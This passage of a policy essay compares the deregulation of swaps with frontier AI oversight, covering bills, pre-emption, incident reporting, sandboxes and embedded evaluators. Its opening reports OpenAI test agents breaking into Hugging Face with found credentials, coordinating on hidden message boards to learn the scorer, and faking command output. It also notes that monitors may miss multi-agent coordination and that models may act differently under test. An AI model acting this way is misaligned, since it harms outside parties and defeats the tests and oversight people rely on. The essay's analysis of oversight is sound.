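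The break-in was part of that effort. An agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious upload that made the site's server return unrelated files, and hundreds of other agents began using it within hours. About 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the scorer worked. Agents had faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that investigators examined.

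*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

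No test designer had listed this failure in advance. A bank validator who checks a model against its stated purpose would have had nothing to check, because the purpose was to solve hacking problems and the agents were trying to get credit for solving them. The victim was an outsider that had never agreed to take part.

The incident also resembles swaps in that someone has to look across many records at once to see the problem. Nobody could trace a chain of swaps to AIG from one dealer's books. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's posting on the forum LessWrong, worried that monitors might miss coordination between agents because no single transcript would make it obvious.

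One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. The July agents were also working under unusual conditions. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it uses in public products, given the agents very large reasoning budgets, and set them some problems that may have been impossible.

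### Objections to the comparison

Nobody has excluded frontier AI from the law in general. Fraud, negligence and computer crime laws still apply to developers, and a bank that loses money through an AI agent must still answer to its supervisor. By contrast, Congress excluded financial swaps from most of futures law.

But AIG also had a supervisor, which did not see the danger. General law also works mostly after harm has happened, and it may be unclear how it applies when a model does something its developer neither intended nor knew about. One current bill would make developers liable in such cases, which suggests its drafters don't trust existing law to do so.

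A second difference is that regulators in 2000 knew how to ask a dealer for its positions, whereas nobody fully knows how to validate a language model. The 2011 bank guidance fitted such models poorly. Testing can fail even for simpler medical software. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

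That is a good argument against extending the old validation rules to language models unchanged. But it does little to justify dropping an inventory of systems or a duty to report failures, because neither requires a theory of how the model works. In July, OpenAI needed a working alarm on what its agents were doing, which is a fairly simple measure.

AI developers also publish much more than swap dealers did. OpenAI released a 37-page account of the break-in and gave outsiders enough records to write their own 91-page account. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for and handle serious risks. The big securities firms, by contrast, sent the CFTC quarterly lists of their largest exposures without naming the other party to each one.

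Those lists were voluntary, though, and so was much of what OpenAI shared. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to the Hugging Face attack and, in practice, to 7–13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or access the internal model behind most of the activity, and they relied heavily on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts. Greenblatt still called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, while commenters on LessWrong argued that an investigation on a company's terms should not count as independent. Both views seem fair. The outside report is far better than a company's word alone, but companies with more to hide will reveal less to an authority that depends on invitations.

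In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. That claim is overstated, given how much developers publish. But the groups are right on the narrower point that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

Finally, strict rules at home might hand the lead to developers elsewhere. CSIS describes a federal government worried that overregulation would chill AI development, and swap dealers made a similar threat in 1998 about business moving to London. The worry is strongest for rules that slow research, since a US law can't slow a laboratory in another country. It is much weaker for reporting rules, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. A reporting duty could also cover every developer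 that sells in the United States, as the EU's duties cover every provider that sells in Europe. Developers might still try to avoid it, as some US banks did when they removed guarantees from their foreign subsidiaries to escape parts of Title VII's swaps rules.

### Whether effects will arrive slowly

All of this assumes that frontier AI's effects will arrive faster than the law can adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug would still spend years in clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.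 When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, legislators have more time than the speed of new releases suggests. But some of the slowness they describe comes from regulation, as with clinical trials, so their forecast can't justify removing the oversight it partly depends on. They don't make that argument. They want to reform institutions and favour a broad set of defences, with more attention to society's resilience.

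Their account also fits some harms better than others. A hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and change its routines before the system can do much good or harm there. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without Hugging Face having to adopt anything. Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with the use of AI in banks and hospitals, but it offers little protection against what happens inside a laboratory.

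### The swaps lag and the release of new models

The last duties that replaced the swaps exclusion took effect 12.1 years after Congress reversed it. In 2026 the leading AI developers usually went weeks or months between major releases. The table shows how many models one developer could release during delays of various lengths if it released one every two months or every six months.

| Delay | Length | New models, one every 2 months | New models, one every 6 months |
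|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank to the last group's initial margin | 12.1 years | 73 | 24 |
| Lehman's failure to the first swap reports | 4.1 years | 25 | 8 |
| Dodd-Frank to the first swap reports | 2.2 years | 13 | 4 |
| FCC's 911 order to its deadline | 193 days | 3 | 1 |

Even the FCC's very quick correction would have taken longer than a model stays its developer's best. A rule written for a particular model, or for a list of capabilities that worried people at the time, would therefore probably be out of date before it took effect. A duty on the developer, such as reporting serious incidents, can still apply when new models replace old ones.

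Regulating AI might not take twelve years, because much of the delay with swaps came from defining who counted as a dealer, dividing the market between two agencies and phasing in clearing for thousands of users. A regulator with about five developers to register would have an easier start. Many new AI models are also modest improvements that don't bring a new kind of risk. Swap dealers constantly invented new contracts, and regulators still wrote rules for the whole class.

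### Attempts to bar state AI laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, but state laws provide some of the powers in the table's last row. Congress can remove those powers by pre-empting the state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In 2000, it pre-empted state gambling laws as they applied to swaps.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add it to the annual defence bill; an earlier one had carried the latest extension of the spaceflight moratorium. Congress passed the defence bill in December without it, but did include provisions on how the military and intelligence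 agencies assess and use AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The 2025 proposals would have taken power from the states and given little to a federal agency, which makes them AI's closest parallel so far to the 2000 Act. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next attempt, a draft called the Great American AI Act, which offered federal oversight of frontier developers in exchange for three years of pre-emption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the pre-emption as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, saw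 it as far broader. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written.

The case for a single national standard is reasonable, because a developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas. But states can supply evidence that federal agencies lack. The best data on faulty laboratory tests came from New York, which had its own review. A three-year limit is better than none, though Congress has extended the spaceflight moratorium eight times.

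In September, Senate negotiators were still drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and by early December none of the three main frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

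State laws therefore remain in force for now, subject to the administration's challenges. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the administration still favours light regulation and could veto anything stricter. Pre-emption of state laws could easily return as a condition of the president's signature.

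### What three federal bills would let an authority see and stop

Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | What the authority could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
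| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | Any advanced model's release, until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; a discussion draft) | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | Models that fail federal standards, capability growth beyond set limits, and development without enough human oversight |

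The first version of the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after their draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work for AI where fixed rules won't. The mortgage crisis is a warning, because credit rating agencies also competed for business and gave high grades to bad securities. Much would depend on who chooses and pays the verifiers.

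In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued for legislation by citing social media, which he says Congress wrongly left to regulate itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, his bill's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the requirement would mainly turn an informal practice into a legal power, which a later administration could not drop so quietly.

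Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, which could in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Act is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, though just one of them, Maloy, is a Republican.

Developers have also tried to shape the law, as swap dealers and Enron did before 2000. Anthropic circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

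The July break-in shows the limits of these designs. OpenAI was not releasing the internal model that did most of the damage, so a requirement for approval before release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act's testing requirement would apply earlier, before a company uses a model internally, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed the message boards in May if they had been able to watch the tests as well as read the results. A duty to report incidents would not have helped in the first week, because OpenAI did not know that an incident had occurred.

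An agency's capacity could matter as much as the text of the law. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that an earlier plan to require testing of models before release would constrain developers only as far as the testing agency's staff and tools allowed. It added that with so few laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A shortage of staff and money also slowed the CFTC's work on Title VII.

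None of the three bills was close to becoming law in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor, and any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. The 18-month delay is shorter than the 26 months between Dodd-Frank and the first swap reports, but still long enough for nine new models at a rate of one every two months.

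## Ways to leave a system out of a regime and still watch it

An authority can collect evidence about a technology before deciding what rules to write. The swap data repositories collected evidence on contracts between dealers, but only after the crisis in which officials had needed it. Several other designs could collect evidence earlier, while a system is still wholly or partly outside the usual regime.

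### Reporting before rules

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. It had no safety standard for either technology, and the order did not require anyone to change a design. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag. They must also report hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

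The agency has used these reports to identify problems that no single crash would have revealed. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after finding four reports of crashes in glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The order also allowed the agency to penalize companies for withholding information. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about twenty feet. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports.

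The data are much less useful for comparing companies, because the order does not collect miles driven. If one company drives 100 million miles and reports 50 crashes, while another drives 5 million and reports 10, the second has four times the crash rate but looks safer from the reports alone. Companies whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes, so they report more. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash and give different values for it.

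Reporting orders are also easy to weaken. Despite speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal this one, the agency kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some of the duties, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and a driver-assistance crash no longer counts merely because the car had to be towed. These losses seem tolerable, since an agency that drops tow-away crashes loses some early warning but still receives reports of injuries.

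### Applying general principles first

Unlike the US banking agencies, Canada and Singapore chose to include generative AI under broad principles and work out the details later. Neither country's text had taken effect by early December 2026.

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), finalized its new version of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it applies from 1 May 2027. The law firm DWW points out that the old version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. That scope is close to the American definition of 2011. The new version covers any method, including AI, that "processes input data to generate results", which easily includes a chatbot that drafts letters.

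Requiring full validation of every system would be unworkable under a definition this broad, so the bank rates each model's risk and matches its checks to the rating. The rating reflects how autonomous the model is and how it affects customers. For every model it identifies, the bank should record at least a name and description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and where the model came from. Models with more than negligible risk also go into an inventory that lists their approved uses, limitations, data sources and next review date. Even a model rated as negligible risk therefore has a record, and an examiner who doubts the rating can ask about it.

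Banks tried to narrow these requirements during the consultation. Some asked whether they could treat low-risk uses separately, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents. Amar Munipalle, an OSFI director, replied in the letter published with *Guideline E-23* that the definition was deliberately broad and that the principles do not vary with the type of algorithm, but that banks could decide how risky such a use was. OSFI also refused a grace period in which banks could check a supplier's update after they had started using it, although a bank may allow limited uses before validation is complete. It made no allowance for cases where suppliers refuse to share documentation, which is hard on small banks because they have little power over large AI developers.

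The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on its AI risk management guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October. They cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Institutions are to apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks and to manage both their own AI and the AI they get from other companies (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). The parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027 and the rest a year later (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

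The weakness of this design is that banks rate the risk of their own systems. If a bank rates an agent as negligible, the agent escapes most of the checks, and the Canadian text doesn't require the bank to send its records to the supervisor unless asked. General principles may also be too general. The day Singapore issued its guidelines, OSFI's superintendent, Peter Routledge, said he was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards for banks, partly because of agents that work with little human oversight. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) describes this as a shift from a largely hands-off approach. There was no draft, and consultation could begin in spring 2027 at the earliest.

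The Canadian principles may need a supplement before they take effect, but that is a weak argument for exclusion. Munipalle wrote that many institutions had already begun work on the reforms in the 2023 draft, so the text was changing banks' practices long before its effective date.

### Relief that expires into coverage

The effect of a sunset clause depends on whether rules are ready to apply when the exclusion ends. When the moratorium on spaceflight safety rules lapsed for five days in May 2024, no company had to change anything, because the Federal Aviation Administration had no rules ready. If the agency had written rules first and then suspended them for new spacecraft, they would have bound every operator from the first day of the lapse.

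The futures regulator used this second arrangement in July 2011, when it postponed many of the new swaps duties for a few months at a time. If it did nothing, the relief would end and the law would apply, so companies had to plan to be covered. The regulator extended the relief more than once, but each time it had to publish an order explaining why it still wasn't ready.

What the authority learns depends on what it asks for in exchange for relief. For example, it could renew the relief only for companies that supply a year of incident data. The 2011 relief mostly gave the agency more time, so it is evidence that the legal mechanism works but not that it produces information.

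The obvious danger is that an agency under pressure could keep extending the relief as readily as Congress has extended the spaceflight moratorium. An agency can also set an expiry date that nobody believes, because enforcing unfinished rules overnight would stop a market. The default that suspended rules apply at expiry is most useful if those rules are modest enough that the agency could let them take effect, such as registration and incident reporting.

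### Triggers and how firms stay below them

An exclusion can also end when a product reaches a certain size, importance or capability. This gives small firms room to experiment, and officials don't have to reconsider the exclusion each time one of them grows.

In 2008, Congress set a trigger for electronic energy contracts based on their importance, but officials took fourteen months to decide that the main gas contract met it. A numerical trigger is quicker. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model reaches 10^25 training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks.

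Numerical thresholds are easier to avoid, though. A swap dealer with $12 billion of yearly business could split it evenly between two companies, putting both below the $8 billion registration threshold. US regulators foresaw this and count affiliated companies together. Avoidance is harder to define for AI. A developer might train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model would then have abilities that its own training computation would not have produced without that output.

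A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If training efficiency doubled every year, which is only an assumption, then after three years a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would be about as capable as one that needed 7.2 × 10^25 at the start. The newer model would fall below the EU threshold even though the older one was far above it. Testing directly for dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but someone must choose the tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

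Officials also learn very little about firms below the threshold, where they most need information if firms are staying just under it. Requiring a short filing at half the threshold would fix much of this. It would take a firm little effort and show which firms had stopped growing at 95% of the threshold.

### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, a few firms try a product on real customers while the authority waives or adapts some rules and watches closely. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one in 2016. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes at least one problem that officials might not have discovered without watching the firms. Banks were refusing accounts to some of them, especially those using blockchain-like technology, and a payment company needs a bank account to do most of its business.

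Most of the better measurements concern the firms. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British scheme. This does not show whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. Investors may simply have taken admission as a sign of the regulator's approval.

Singapore is planning a sandbox for AI agents that make payments. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, describes two uses that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will test with the Future of Finance Institute. In one, an agent watches a company's cash and upcoming bills, decides when to move funds, and moves them as digital tokens that represent bank deposits. In the other, customers' agents send payment instructions, and the bank verifies each agent's identity and authority before it pays.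 One lesson MAS drew from an earlier project on agents in finance is that an agent's instructions should state its limits. That is sensible, but MAS could have reached it without a project. It is harder to know how often agents exceed those limits, which a live trial could begin to measure.

A sandbox trial would have to be large to catch rare errors. If an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, a trial of 2,000 payments has only about an 18% chance of including a single error. Firms in a sandbox also know that officials are watching, and careful firms are more likely to apply.

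The proposed US SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would work more like a system of waivers than a trial. An AI company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks and report harm within 72 hours, so the government would get some information. But the White House could overrule an agency that refused a waiver, and in ten years an industry could come to depend on the waivers, which would make the experience with laboratory tests more relevant than the experience with sandboxes.

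### Approval before sale

After the financial crisis, several legal scholars proposed treating new financial products somewhat like new drugs. *License to Deal* (Omarova 2012) proposed that before selling a complex product, a firm should have to show that the product served a real economic purpose, that the firm could manage it, and that it would not endanger the financial system. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl 2013) proposed that an agency reject any product that people were likely to use more for gambling than for insurance.

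The idea had a precedent in the futures market. For about 25 years, exchanges needed the regulator's approval for each new contract and had to show that the contract served an economic purpose. The 2000 Act that excluded swaps also let exchanges certify new contracts themselves.

Requiring approval gives an authority more information before the first sale than any other design, because the firm has to hand over its product's design, its tests and its reasons. The usual objection is that approval delays useful products along with harmful ones. How much this matters depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that firms propose twenty products, of which nineteen would each be worth $100 million a year and one would do $5 billion of damage. Holding all of them back for a year costs $1.9 billion. If the reviewers always catch the harmful product, the delay prevents $5 billion of damage, but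 if they catch it less than 38% of the time, the delay costs more on average than it saves.

Credit default swaps would have been hard to assess for approval, because doing so would have required forecasting how many buyers would be hedging and how many would be betting. A general-purpose AI model is even harder to assess, for the same reasons that make it impractical for the FDA to clear every use of a chatbot. Approval looks more practical for a narrow power, such as an agent's ability to move money without asking anyone.

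### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, citing the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

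Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential details. The first big test came three weeks later, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

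A reader therefore knows that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is, but has to take the conclusions largely on trust. This is better than a redaction nobody can see. Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies only to publication, so an obvious improvement would be to let a government official with a duty of confidentiality read the missing material, as bank examiners do every day with documents they are not allowed to publish.

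*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the access began, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it is independent, but not enough to establish it. Gyges is plainly right about revocation. Anthropic could ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners, so an authority should use the information embedded evaluators provide but can't depend on it.

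### An agent that moves customers' money

Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, said in November 2026 that when an AI agent contacts a bank, the bank does not know whether the customer has fully authorised the agent or whether the agent is keeping to its instructions. Some customers give agents their passwords, which Chia advised against, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). A payment made by an agent with the customer's password can look to the bank exactly like one the customer made.

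Suppose a company offers an agent that pays people's bills from accounts at many banks. In its first year it makes 5 million payments and sends 500 to the wrong account, 300 of them during one weekend after the developer updated the underlying model. Under the OCC's ranking, this is a high-risk system even if its software is simple, because it can start transactions. The table shows, for each design, what an authority would probably know at the end of the year if it had used only that one.

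| Design | What the authority would know | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Several hundred errors with dates, including the bad weekend | The error rate, unless it also asked for the number of payments |
| General principles | On request, which banks use the agent themselves, who is responsible for it and what limits they set | Agents that customers bring with them |
| Expiring relief | Whatever evidence it made a condition of renewal | Anything it had not thought to ask for |
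| Size trigger | That the company had passed, say, a million payments | Everything before that point, and why payments went wrong |
| Sandbox | Full records of perhaps 2,000 payments, most likely with no error among them | The weekend, since the trial would probably be too small or already over |
| Approval before sale | How the company designed and tested the original agent | The effect of the update, unless changes also need approval |
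| Evaluators at the developer | How the developer tested its update, and possibly whether its staff knew of a fault | What happened at the banks |

Incident reports work best in this case, mainly because the failure was sudden and left victims who complained. They would work less well for a slow harm, such as an agent that steers customers toward accounts with slightly higher fees. Nobody would report that, so examiners would have to find it in a bank's records, or an evaluator would have to find it in the developer's tests.

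The reports can also miss errors. If half the customers had given the agent their passwords, their banks might well treat 250 of the 500 errors as customers' own mistakes and report only the rest. The "know your agent" protocol that MAS is developing would address this by telling the bank the agent's identity and origins, which customer it represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. The bank could then open a separate secure channel for the agent, as Goh describes. Banks could also use that channel to count agents' payments and so calculate an error rate, which the crash data for cars still don't allow.
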